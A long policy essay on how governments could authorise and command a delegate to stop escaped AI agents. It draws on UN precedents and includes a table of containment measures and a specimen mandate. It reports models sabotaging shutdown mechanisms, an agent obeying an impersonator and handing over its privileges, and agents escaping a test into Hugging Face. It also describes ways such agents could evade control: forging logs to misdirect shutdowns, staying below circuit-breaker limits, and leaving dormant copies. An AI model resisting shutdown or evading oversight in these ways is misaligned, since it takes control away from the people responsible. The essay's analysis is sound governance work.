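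Air strikes began two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign. Its aircraft flew about 9,700 strike sorties in seven months. They hit tanks and artillery near besieged towns, but also command centres and government compounds in Tripoli. Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the rebels and denied that this amounted to an occupation. France also parachuted weapons to the rebels. Paragraph 4 applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo that the Council had imposed in February, and France took this to mean it could supply arms to protect civilians. On October 20 NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving Sirte. Qaddafi was in it, and rebels caught and killed him.

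The dispute was about when civilians stopped being "under threat of attack". A town is arguably under threat as long as a hostile government has an army that can reach it. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that their mandate did not include removing Qaddafi by force, but that NATO would have to continue its operations while he remained in power. On that reading, NATO could finish protecting civilians only once the government had changed. South Africa, which had voted for the resolution, accused NATO of abusing it.

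NATO replied that it had kept to the mandate. It said it attacked military targets, not individuals, that the command centres were directing attacks on civilians, and that it had not known Qaddafi was in the convoy. A UN commission of inquiry later found that NATO had tried hard to avoid civilian casualties, though it confirmed 60 civilian deaths in five of the strikes it examined. That finding addresses how carefully NATO fought but not whether it pursued the right aim. In 2016 the foreign affairs committee of Britain's own House of Commons concluded that an operation to protect civilians had drifted into a policy of changing the government.

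NATO's legal case was stronger than its critics acknowledged, because the Council had let the intervening states decide what was necessary. But this discretion made it harder for the Council to agree afterwards. *The UN Security Council in the 21st Century* (von Einsiedel, Malone and Stagno Ugarte, 2015) describes how the permanent members' divisions over Libya extended to Syria. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria that did not authorise force, and Russia's ambassador cited Libya in explaining his vote.

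In November 2011 Brazil proposed rules called "responsibility while protecting". The name referred to the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states may act through the UN when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. Any authorisation to use force would have legal, operational and time limits. Those using force would have to cause as little violence as possible and never more harm than the Security Council had authorised them to prevent. The Council would also monitor how they interpreted the mandate. Western governments worried that the rules would make operations unworkable, and the Council never adopted them.

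A mandate to "take all necessary measures to protect the public from OpenAI's agents" would be too broad. Someone can restart an agent as long as its model exists, so the delegate could argue that protecting the public requires destroying the model or closing the research programme that produced it.

### What court orders can reach

A mandate can also be too narrow. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes how Apple responded when an American court ordered it to let app developers link to payment pages outside its store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them, limited where they could appear and added a screen to put users off. The court held Apple in contempt. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an order that does not mention what it did. An AI developer ordered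 to suspend one named model could similarly offer nearly the same model under a new name.

A court may block an order that covers too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first order. A delegate that suspended all of a company's models over one model's conduct would invite the same objection that the judge had to the first order.

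American regulators can already order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the models it had built from users' facial data without proper consent. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. Perez notes that outsiders cannot readily check such a claim, since a company can copy a model quickly and disguise it with further training. Courts disagree about how far their orders extend. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove certain search results worldwide, but two years later the EU's Court of Justice declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case.

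To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two AI models from rival companies classify about 1,400 publicly reported incidents. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nothing had stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing depended on the type of harm. For deepfakes and fraud, someone usually had the practical means to intervene but no clear legal authority, while for vehicles, robots and AI agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The two models agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only about 60 per cent of cases, so the finding about what was missing is less certain than the finding that most systems were not stopped. If it is right, a mandate would help most against harms like deepfakes, and for agents, governments would also have to make companies build the means of stopping them beforehand.

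### Measures from mild to severe

Frazier and his co-author, Lisa Klaassen, found it unclear what a kill switch would shut off. The AI Kill Switch Act partly settles this. According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), companies would have to be able to restrict, throttle, suspend or completely shut down their models. All of these steps depend on the AI company. But Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that other organisations control the chips, data centres and networks that a system needs, and each can stop part of it.

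The table lists the main measures in rough order of severity. The order depends partly on scale, since suspending a model with 100 million users does more damage than blocking one network address.

| Measure | Who must obey | What innocent users lose | Can the delegate undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Anyone who holds logs or copies of the system | Some privacy, if companies keep data they would have deleted | Yes, by allowing deletion later |
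| Cut off the agents' credentials | The services that issued them | Access, if they share an account or key with the agents | Yes, usually within hours |
| Suspend a model | The developer and any other company that offers the model | The model and every product that relies on it | Mostly; access returns, but lost working time does not |
| Stop computation | The cloud provider | Other work on the same machines | Partly; unsaved work may be gone |
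| Block traffic | Internet providers and network operators | Websites and services that share the blocked addresses | The block, yes; the missed messages and payments, not always |
| Act on machines abroad | Nobody, because the delegate enters the machines itself | Anything else that runs on them | Only if it saved a copy first, and the diplomatic damage may last |

#### Evidence and credentials

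The order to preserve evidence should come first, because a shutdown can erase what running agents hold in memory. This order is mild, but it can reduce users' privacy. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted.

A credential is a password or digital key that gives access to an account. Perez explains why revoking one works even against an agent that resists. A model only produces text, so to send an email it needs an ordinary program to read its output and send the message from an email account. If the email provider closes that account, the model can no longer send anything through it.

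This is safer than telling the model to stop. Perez cites experiments on 13 models in which some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those tests used contrived situations, and a benchmark with more realistic ones found resistance in about 16 per cent of cases. Both rates are too high for an emergency measure to depend on the model's cooperation.

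An agent can also obey an order it should refuse. In another case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match the name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges. A mandate therefore has to specify how people and systems can recognise a genuine order.

#### Suspending a model

Suspending a popular model affects people far from the incident. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that British customers lost Anthropic's two models without warning when the company withdrew them in June. Anthropic later trained a filter against the safeguard bypass that had worried the US government, and access returned in stages.

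The suspension may also fail to stop the agent. An agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, said in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. His conclusion is too strong for agents that need commercial models, since each company can close the accounts they use. It is more persuasive for an agent that runs an openly available model on rented machines.

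#### Stopping computation

A cloud provider can stop one customer's program, disconnect one chip or shut down an entire data centre. The mandate should require the delegate to start by stopping the program, because other customers may share the building and even the machine.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that American officials could not cut the electricity to a rogue AI agent both quickly and lawfully. They would first have to locate the agent. Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not shut it down, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If companies did not cooperate, the government would realistically have to go to court.

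Stopping a system abruptly can cause a disaster. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire in the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut off the engine, following the railway's instructions. The engine had been supplying the air brakes, and without it the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, killing 47 people. An AI system may likewise be doing something that others depend on, such as scheduling deliveries to hospitals. It may also have given other programs instructions that they will carry out after it stops.

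#### Blocking traffic and entering machines abroad

Internet providers can block a single address or cut connections among thousands of addresses. Even a single address may serve many websites. When Microsoft seized No-IP's traffic in 2014, it disrupted far more innocent users than it had expected. An agent with several servers can also move to an unblocked address.

When the delegate enters a machine in another country, there is no intermediary company to question the order. If the country has not consented, the entry is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. Officials there may also mistake the operation for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated meeting of the US president's security advisers in which participants had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could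 shape an international response. A foreign government that discovers a delegate's software in its hospitals would also need to work out who was behind it.

#### Choosing a measure

According to Feldgoise and colleagues, whoever issues a shutdown order must determine where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal who uses a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may require several broader measures at once.

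Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, doubts that governments can do this quickly. He told Reason that the AI Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum requirements and then stop competing on safety. The Hugging Face intrusion supports his doubt about speed, since for days nobody outside OpenAI could have identified whose account to close. His fear of misuse is a good reason to limit a mandate to one incident and to named targets. His objection about competition applies more to permanent duties on companies than to a week of enforcement.

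### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request, because every request passes through those servers. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer. The developer cannot shut down those copies and often does not know who holds them.

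A court can order a person to delete a copy, but only if someone can find that person and the court has authority over them. Owners can also rename the file or train the model further, so that a search for the original file misses it. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and they kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to take copies down.

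A delegate could still slow the spread by ordering hosting platforms to stop offering the file and cloud providers to stop running it. The order to cloud providers would matter most for the largest models, which need several expensive data-centre chips, while small ones run on a laptop. Both orders would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, relied on an openly available model to analyse the July attack. The recall of open weights should never be a mandate's aim, because the delegate could not achieve it and could always claim to need more time.

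### The most drastic options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) is a study for the American research organisation RAND. It examined three measures that one government could in principle take alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

One option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. When the United States tested a weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, it knocked out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged satellites. The pulse would affect a hospital's servers as well as a rogue system's. Another nuclear power might also take the explosion for the start of a war.

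Another option is to shut down the internet worldwide. This would interrupt payments, emergency communications and the work of the people trying to stop the system. Copies of the system already running in data centres could continue to run there. A complete shutdown would also be extremely hard to carry out because no single organisation controls the internet.

The remaining option is to release a specialised AI system to find and disable the rogue one. The delegate would then have two systems to control, and the second would enter other people's machines on the delegate's authority.

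*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that the study found none of the three reliable and warned of enormous collateral damage. By contrast, Vermeer told USA Today that stopping an AI system in a single building could be "trivially easy". Colgan and colleagues' findings suggest that this is optimistic when the operator refuses to help, but stopping a system in one building would still do far less damage. This difference is a strong argument for letting a delegate use mild measures early, while a system is in a few known places.

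A mandate to use "all necessary measures" could arguably cover all three options. Governments should have to vote separately on using any of them, because damage such as a burnt-out power grid would remain after the delegate's power expired.

### A specimen mandate

No government has adopted the illustrative text below. Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test, break into a platform like Hugging Face and copy themselves to rented servers in several of the nine countries that signed the Paris Declaration. Suppose also that the nine governments have passed the necessary national laws and chosen Britain's institute as their delegate.

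| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| **1. Aim.** The delegate shall stop the agents described in the annex from entering or damaging other people's computer systems. | Engineers can check whether this has happened. "Protect the public" would invite the same argument as in Libya. |
| **2. Targets.** The delegate may act only against accounts, credentials, addresses and machines listed in the annex. It may add one if records that the agents could not have altered show that they are using it. It must tell the nine governments within an hour. | The agents could move to a new server before nine governments had time to vote. |
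| **3. Measures.** The delegate may order those who control the targets to preserve records, revoke credentials, suspend the agents' access to a model, stop computation or block traffic. | A company or a court can compare any order with this list. |
| **4. Least disruption.** The delegate must choose the least disruptive measure likely to work, and record why it rejected milder ones. | California's report proposes a similar rule. The written reasons let others check the choice. |
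| **5. Reach.** The delegate may act only in the nine countries. Elsewhere it may ask for help. | The nine governments cannot give it power over a server in Virginia. |
| **6. Safe stop.** Before stopping computation, the delegate must ask what else depends on the machines. It must let essential services move first, unless waiting would do more harm. | When American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air land first. |
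| **7. Genuine orders.** Every order must name its target and carry the delegate's digital signature. Recipients must refuse unsigned orders. | Otherwise a criminal, or one of the agents, could impersonate the delegate. |
| **8. Seized material.** The delegate may copy model weights and data only to stop the agents or preserve evidence. It must give the evidence to a court under seal and delete its own copies when the mandate ends. Nobody may use the material to build or improve a model, for commercial gain or for intelligence. | Companies and their home governments would resist a delegate that might keep their most valuable secrets. |
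| **9. Prohibitions.** The delegate may not use physical force, cut public electricity or internet services, release an AI system to hunt the agents, or halt the developer's unrelated research. | The clause rules out the most drastic measures and stops the aim from growing. |
| **10. Reports and end date.** The delegate must report each order within a day. Its power ends on the date in the annex. | The governments can see what the delegate is doing while they can still correct it. |

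The ban on keeping weights would be the hardest clause to enforce because, as with Everalbum's deletion, nobody could readily verify that no copy remained. The delegate should therefore avoid taking weights where it can. A court could instead order the developer to keep a sealed copy on its own premises, with an inspector from another signatory recording who opened it. If the delegate had to take a copy, the same inspector could watch the storage from the first day, which is far easier than proving afterwards that no second copy exists.

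The power to add targets is the most open to abuse, because whoever controls the annex controls how far the operation spreads. Agents that could edit a server's logs might also exploit this power by making an innocent company's machines look like their next refuge, so that the delegate shuts those machines down. Clause 2 therefore requires records from a source outside the agents' control, such as the cloud provider's billing system or an internet provider's traffic data.

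## Who gives orders during the operation

The specimen mandate lets the delegate order a cloud provider to stop the agents' machines. It does not specify who in the delegate's office may sign the order, or what an engineer in Paris should do if her government objects. Existing law offers little guidance. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements on stopping a system. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may restart.

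The operation has three levels. *Political control* is the power to decide what the operation must achieve and whether it continues. *Operational command* is the power to decide who does what, and in what order. *Technical execution* is doing the work, such as typing the command that stops a machine. In the block of flats, the association decides that the leak must stop, the caretaker decides which valve to close, and he may send his son to the basement to close it.

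Each level needs a named person. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and for more than twenty minutes riders walked past a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. In an AI incident, several governments and companies could likewise notice the danger and each assume that another had called the developer.

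### One commander: Korea and East Timor

Under a unified command, all participants take operational orders from one commander. The Security Council has asked for this arrangement many times, including in Haiti in 1994, Kosovo in 1999 and Iraq in 2003, as the compilation *Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023) shows.

The earliest case was Korea. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council recommended that members put their forces under a unified command led by the United States, and asked Washington to choose the commander. President Truman chose General Douglas MacArthur, who took his orders from the American government. The Council asked Washington only for reports "as appropriate". It had adopted these resolutions while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings, and once the Soviet delegate returned in August, he could veto any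 new instructions.

This arrangement let troops from 16 UN members fight under one plan, but the other governments had little say in that plan. Britain had soldiers in Korea but no vote on how MacArthur used them. In December 1950, after Truman said publicly that the use of the atomic bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to voice his concern. The commander's authority also had limits. In June 1953, South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, who opposed the coming armistice, ordered the release of about 27,000 prisoners of war without the UN commander's permission.

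The operation in East Timor went better. In September 1999, militias were killing people and burning towns after the territory voted for independence from Indonesia. Indonesia agreed to a foreign force, and the Council authorised one under a unified command to restore security, protect the UN mission and help with aid. Australia led the force, with Major General Peter Cosgrove in command and a Thai deputy. The Council had said from the start that UN peacekeepers should replace the force as soon as possible, and they took over in February 2000. Many of the soldiers stayed on under the new commander.

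Even this operation had a fatal misunderstanding. In October 1999, Australian troops and Indonesian security forces exchanged fire near the border, and an Indonesian policeman died. The two sides had maps that placed the border differently. In an AI operation, the delegate and a cloud provider could make the equivalent mistake by working from different lists of machines.

### Two keys: Bosnia

In Bosnia, the UN had peacekeepers on the ground and NATO had the aircraft. NATO could bomb a target in support of the peacekeepers only if both organisations agreed, an arrangement known as the dual key. The UN had good reason to want a veto, because its peacekeepers were exposed to retaliation. In May 1995, Bosnian Serb forces responded to NATO air strikes by taking hundreds of them hostage.

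On July 6, 1995, Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica, a town that the Council had declared a safe area and a Dutch battalion was guarding. The battalion's requests for air support had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb, where the force commander, General Bernard Janvier, and the civilian envoy, Yasushi Akashi, made the decision. On the evening of July 10, Janvier decided to hold off on air support.

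The next morning, the Dutch expected a NATO air attack at about 6:50 a.m., while their superiors waited for them to request one. NATO aircraft flew until they ran low on fuel and returned to Italy. Janvier and Akashi approved an attack around noon, and the first bombs fell at about 2:40 p.m., as the town was falling. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

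Faster approval might not have saved the town, because the UN commanders also doubted that bombing would work and feared for the hostages. Still, the UN moved its key from Akashi to the military commanders. After a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market on August 28, the UN and NATO quickly agreed to act, and a NATO air campaign began less than two days later. In December, the Council authorised a new force in Bosnia under unified command.

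Requiring a second person to approve a severe measure makes sense, provided that person is on duty and has a deadline. Requiring more approvals quickly becomes impractical. If each of nine governments has a 95 per cent chance of answering within an hour, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all nine answer within the hour is only about 63 per cent.

### The host keeps command: nuclear accidents

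In 1986, after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on assistance in nuclear accidents. A country that asks for help under the convention directs and supervises the assistance on its own territory, unless the parties agree otherwise. The assisting government names someone to take charge of its staff and equipment, and that person works with the host country's authorities.

This division suited the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which scavengers opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died from the radiation. Brazil's nuclear energy commission ran the response with help from foreign specialists.

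The drawback is that outside help can't start until the host asks for it. When the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, an accident the convention didn't cover, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian help. The last survivors had probably died within hours, so accepting sooner might not have saved them. But in four days, escaped AI agents could copy themselves to many more machines.

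An AI operation could combine these arrangements. The nine governments would keep political control through the mandate, and one commander at the delegate would decide who does what. Each host would name an authority to make the delegate's orders binding in its territory. For mild measures, the host would agree beforehand to make the orders binding without a new decision.

### Following one stop order

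Suppose the escaped agents run on six rented machines in France. They depend on the American developer's model, which they reach with stolen account keys, and they receive instructions from a relay server through a British network operator. At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, the duty officer at Britain's AI Security Institute decides that the developer should revoke the keys, the cloud provider should save the machines' memory and pause them, and the network operator should block the relay. All three should act at the same time so that the agents cannot move elsewhere between one action and the next.

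| Who has to act | How they could refuse | What could delay them | What they could misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers who approve the list of targets | One says the incident is outside the mandate | They want proof of who owns the agents | They take "stop the agents" to mean "suspend the model" |
| Delegate's duty officer | She finds the evidence too weak | She waits for her director to wake up | She uses yesterday's list of machines |
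| Developer in California | It declines, because the mandate lets the delegate only ask | Its lawyers check whether it may act on a foreign request | Staff revoke one stolen key and miss the others |
| French authority | It invokes a national reservation | Its lawyer wants the order in French | It treats the order as a request for information |
| Cloud provider in France | It disputes the digital signature | Only an absent colleague has access to those machines | An engineer deletes the machines and loses the evidence |
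| Network operator in Britain | It says the block would cut off other customers | Weekend changes need a second engineer | An engineer blocks a thousand addresses instead of one |

The developer is the weakest point, because the order does not bind it. The duty officer therefore needs a contact in Washington who can find an American agency with the power to give the order, if one exists. Meanwhile, the French provider can stop the machines even if the developer refuses.

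Small ambiguities in an order can ruin its timing. If an order gives the time as "03:00" without a time zone, the French engineer will act an hour before the British one. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance after a confused radio exchange, and his Boeing 747 hit another, killing 583 people. Aviation authorities afterwards tightened the wording of radio calls and the rules on reading instructions back. Recipients of a stop order should likewise repeat the target, the action and the time before they act. Afterwards they should report whether the agents' traffic has stopped, since a machine can accept a command and keep running.

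### Declaring national reservations beforehand

A reservation, which soldiers call a caveat, is a government's limit on what others may order its people to do. Hidden reservations are dangerous because the commander discovers them during the operation. In June 1999, NATO's supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways at Pristina airport in Kosovo to stop Russian reinforcements from landing. Mike Jackson, the British general who led the force on the ground, refused because he feared a clash with Russia, and London supported him. Jackson was probably right, but Clark had made his plan without knowing that he could not carry it out.

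When a state joins the nuclear assistance convention, it can declare that certain provisions on immunities and compensation will not bind it, so the other members know before an accident which ones it has excluded.

The nine governments could keep a similar register for AI incidents. For example, France might declare that nobody may pause a machine used by a hospital without approval from the health ministry's duty officer. The entry should give a telephone number that someone answers at night, a deadline of perhaps thirty minutes, and what happens if no one responds by then. Without a response, an order to pause a hospital's machine should probably be treated as refused, while an order to preserve evidence should be treated as approved.

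Governments should be able to add reservations between incidents. A reservation added during an operation should apply only to later orders. A government could still break that rule and withdraw its consent, but it would have to do so openly. The register would need good protection, because AI agents that read it could use it to find places to hide.

### Who approves what, and how to practise

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes that more severe measures require higher-level approval. It covers situations where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts wider infrastructure, such as a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 shuts down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The paper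 recommends using each class only when the damage from the incident is at least roughly as large as the damage from the containment.

In the British institute's case, a duty officer could approve Class 0 measures, while the institute's director and the host government would both have to approve Class 1 measures. The specimen mandate rules out Class 2, so only a new vote by the nine governments could permit it.

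The classes are not yet precise enough for someone to use under pressure. Gruetzemacher lists releasing an AI system against the rogue one under Class 0, but a footnote puts the same measure in Class 1. He also acknowledges that the framework does not discuss international coordination, although no country could contain a widely distributed system alone without violating other countries' sovereignty.

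RAND's work suggests that governments and developers are poorly prepared to make such decisions. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare rapid containment measures. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

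*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members managing a simulated crisis. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. The officials had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating what they were facing. International negotiations were too slow, and governments depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Then a rival released an equally capable model with open weights, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

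Exercises like these mainly test political control. A delegate also needs to test the levels below that, for instance by asking a cloud provider to pause a harmless program at 3 a.m. on a Sunday without warning. The organisers could measure how long each person took and whether anyone stopped the wrong machine. They should also occasionally send a forged order to see whether the recipient refuses it.

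### Who would answer in Washington

A 2016 presidential directive, PPD-41, divided the American government's response to cyber incidents among several agencies. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, leads efforts to investigate and pursue attackers. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, leads efforts to help victims. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence support. A company whose systems are under attack remains responsible for them. For a significant incident, the agencies form a coordination group, but this does not let one agency command another.

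In the Hugging Face intrusion, the FBI could have investigated the attack while CISA helped Hugging Face recover. But the directive gives no agency the job of ordering an American company to stop a test. CISA may also struggle to help victims recover. By late November it had lost a third of its staff and had no confirmed director, according to YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026).

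Foreign partners could also misunderstand the American terminology. In guidance from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office, "unified command" means that several agencies lead together. A British officer who heard that Washington had set up a unified command might expect a single commander.

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

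The Force can study the problem and advise the president. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it will review how agencies learn of AI incidents and recommend ways to respond better, including with existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches. The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline would be in early February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

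No published document lets the Force order a company to stop a system. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted that the announcement did not specify the group's authority, and that nothing released by then gave it a role in enforcing the White House accord. The Force's members keep the powers of their own offices, so the Federal Trade Commission can still take a company to court. But the Commerce Department, which issued the June order to Anthropic, is not among the group's four leaders. If the British duty officer phoned Clayton, he could help her find the right agency, but he could not sign the order as head of the Force.

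### How much to automate

Automatic containment could stop an AI system before it spreads from data centres to personal computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as much harder on personal computers.

Gruetzemacher would automate the response mainly to accidental losses of control, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends *circuit-breakers*, which interrupt the activity as soon as a measurement crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. Against a system that resists control, he prefers deliberate steps approved by people, because such a system adapts to each step. But he does not explain how to tell the two kinds of incident apart as they begin, so the first measures should suit both.

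Circuit-breakers in financial markets have sometimes backfired. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges automatically halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to price funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker for its whole stock market and suspended it within a week, partly because investors had rushed to sell before it closed the market. An AI agent that knew what level of activity would trigger a breaker could similarly stay just below that level.

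Whether to automate a measure depends on the cost of false alarms and the cost of waiting for a person. Suppose one real incident happens each year, and waiting an hour for a person to act adds $3 million in damage. If an automatic measure pauses a single account at a cost of $20,000 and is triggered wrongly 100 times a year, the false alarms cost $2 million, so automation is worthwhile. If the measure suspends a popular model at a cost of $50 million, even one false alarm a year costs far more than waiting.

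A circuit-breaker would have suited the tests that led to the July intrusion. OpenAI had meant to isolate its hacking tests, so almost any connection from a test machine to the public internet signaled trouble. A breaker that paused the test at the first such connection would have raised few false alarms. If it had worked, it could have stopped the agents before they entered Hugging Face's production systems, and OpenAI would not have needed a delegate.

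A delegate should automate much less. It could let software revoke a stolen key or pause a listed machine in countries that have agreed to this in the register, but the measure should lapse after an hour unless the duty officer confirms it. A person should always decide whether to suspend a model, block a network or enter a machine abroad.

Gruetzemacher goes further in two places. He wants a circuit-breaker to disconnect the system if someone tampers with the breaker. That makes sense for a test machine but could be dangerous for a system that schedules hospital deliveries. In a footnote on Class 2, he suggests that protocols may be needed to shut down infrastructure by default if nobody can reach the people in charge of it. A storm or a cut cable could then black out a country that no AI system had attacked. If communications fail, operators should keep using the measures they already have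 permission for and leave the power on.

People should also decide when to reconnect a system. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies that restart when containment ends. The duty officer should therefore have an outside evaluator look for remaining copies before letting the machines reconnect one at a time, with the relay still blocked.

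## Time limits, renewal and expiry

Under the specimen mandate, the institute's enforcement power ends on a date set in the annex, but the nine governments still have to choose that date. They also need to know what happens if, when it arrives, they disagree about whether to renew the power.

A *sunset clause* ends a power on a set date unless the authorising body renews it. The caretaker in the block of flats has one, because he must return the key by Sunday evening. If the owners' association had set no deadline, it would have to vote again to get the key back, and a few owners who liked the caretaker might block that vote.

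### The reverse veto

A permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to prolong a measure as well as to block one. If a measure has no end date, the Council must take a new decision to end it, and any permanent member can veto that decision. David Caron described this as the *reverse veto* in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993).

Suppose the Council authorises the United States to disconnect a rogue AI system from servers around the world and sets no end date. Two weeks later, the other fourteen members agree that the danger has passed and propose a resolution to end the operation. The United States vetoes it, and the operation continues. If the original authorisation had expired after two weeks, the United States would have needed eight other votes to renew it, with no veto from China, France, Russia or Britain.

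| | No end date | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council has to vote for | Ending the power | Continuing the power |
| Votes needed | Nine, with no permanent member against | Nine, with no permanent member against |
| Result if one permanent member votes against | The power continues | The power ends |
| Result if seven members withhold their votes | The power continues | The power ends |

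A drawback of sunset clauses is that they let a single permanent member of the UN Security Council end a measure that most members still want. In August 2023, thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew sanctions over the conflict in Mali, but Russia voted against and the sanctions lapsed. A permanent member can also use the deadline to bargain. In November 2021, the Council renewed the mandate of the European force in Bosnia only after diplomats removed references to the international official overseeing the peace agreement, whose appointment Russia rejected.

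The Council can choose in advance which side benefits from a deadlock. When it lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it allowed a party to the nuclear deal to complain of a serious breach, after which the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. In September 2025 only four members voted to keep them lifted, and the sanctions returned, although Russia and China disputed that the procedure was valid. A resolution on an AI incident could similarly end the delegate's power as soon as any nine members request it, even if permanent members object. The permanent members would have to accept this clause at the start, when they want the operation and have a reason to compromise.

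A unanimity rule would give each of the nine governments a veto, even though none is a permanent member. If ending the mandate required a unanimous vote, Britain could keep its own institute in charge, much as either the United States or China could block a change on the two-member council in the MIRI draft. If renewal required a unanimous vote, France could end the operation to spare a French cloud provider. A safer rule would give Britain no vote and require five of the other eight governments to vote for renewal.

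### Iraq and the authority that never expired

Resolution 678 gave Iraq until January 15, 1991, to leave Kuwait but set no deadline for the coalition to finish its operation. The coalition drove Iraqi forces out by the end of February. In April, Resolution 687 set ceasefire terms that required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to accept inspections. The Council did not say whether the coalition's authority under Resolution 678 had ended.

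That silence mattered twelve years later, when Britain and the United States relied on Resolution 678 to justify invading Iraq. They argued that it had authorised force to restore peace and security in the area as well as to free Kuwait, and that Resolution 687 had only suspended this authority, on condition that Iraq disarm. The Council itself found in Resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations, so they argued that the condition had failed and the authority had revived.

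The two governments could point to a precedent. In January 1993, after the Council's president warned Iraq about its breaches, American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then the UN secretary-general, said the raid had a mandate under Resolution 678.

Opponents replied that the 1990 authority was tied to the invasion of Kuwait, and that nobody who voted for it had agreed to overthrow Iraq's government. The Council had reserved any further steps for itself in Resolution 687. The further meeting it had promised in Resolution 1441 would have had little purpose if individual states could already go to war.

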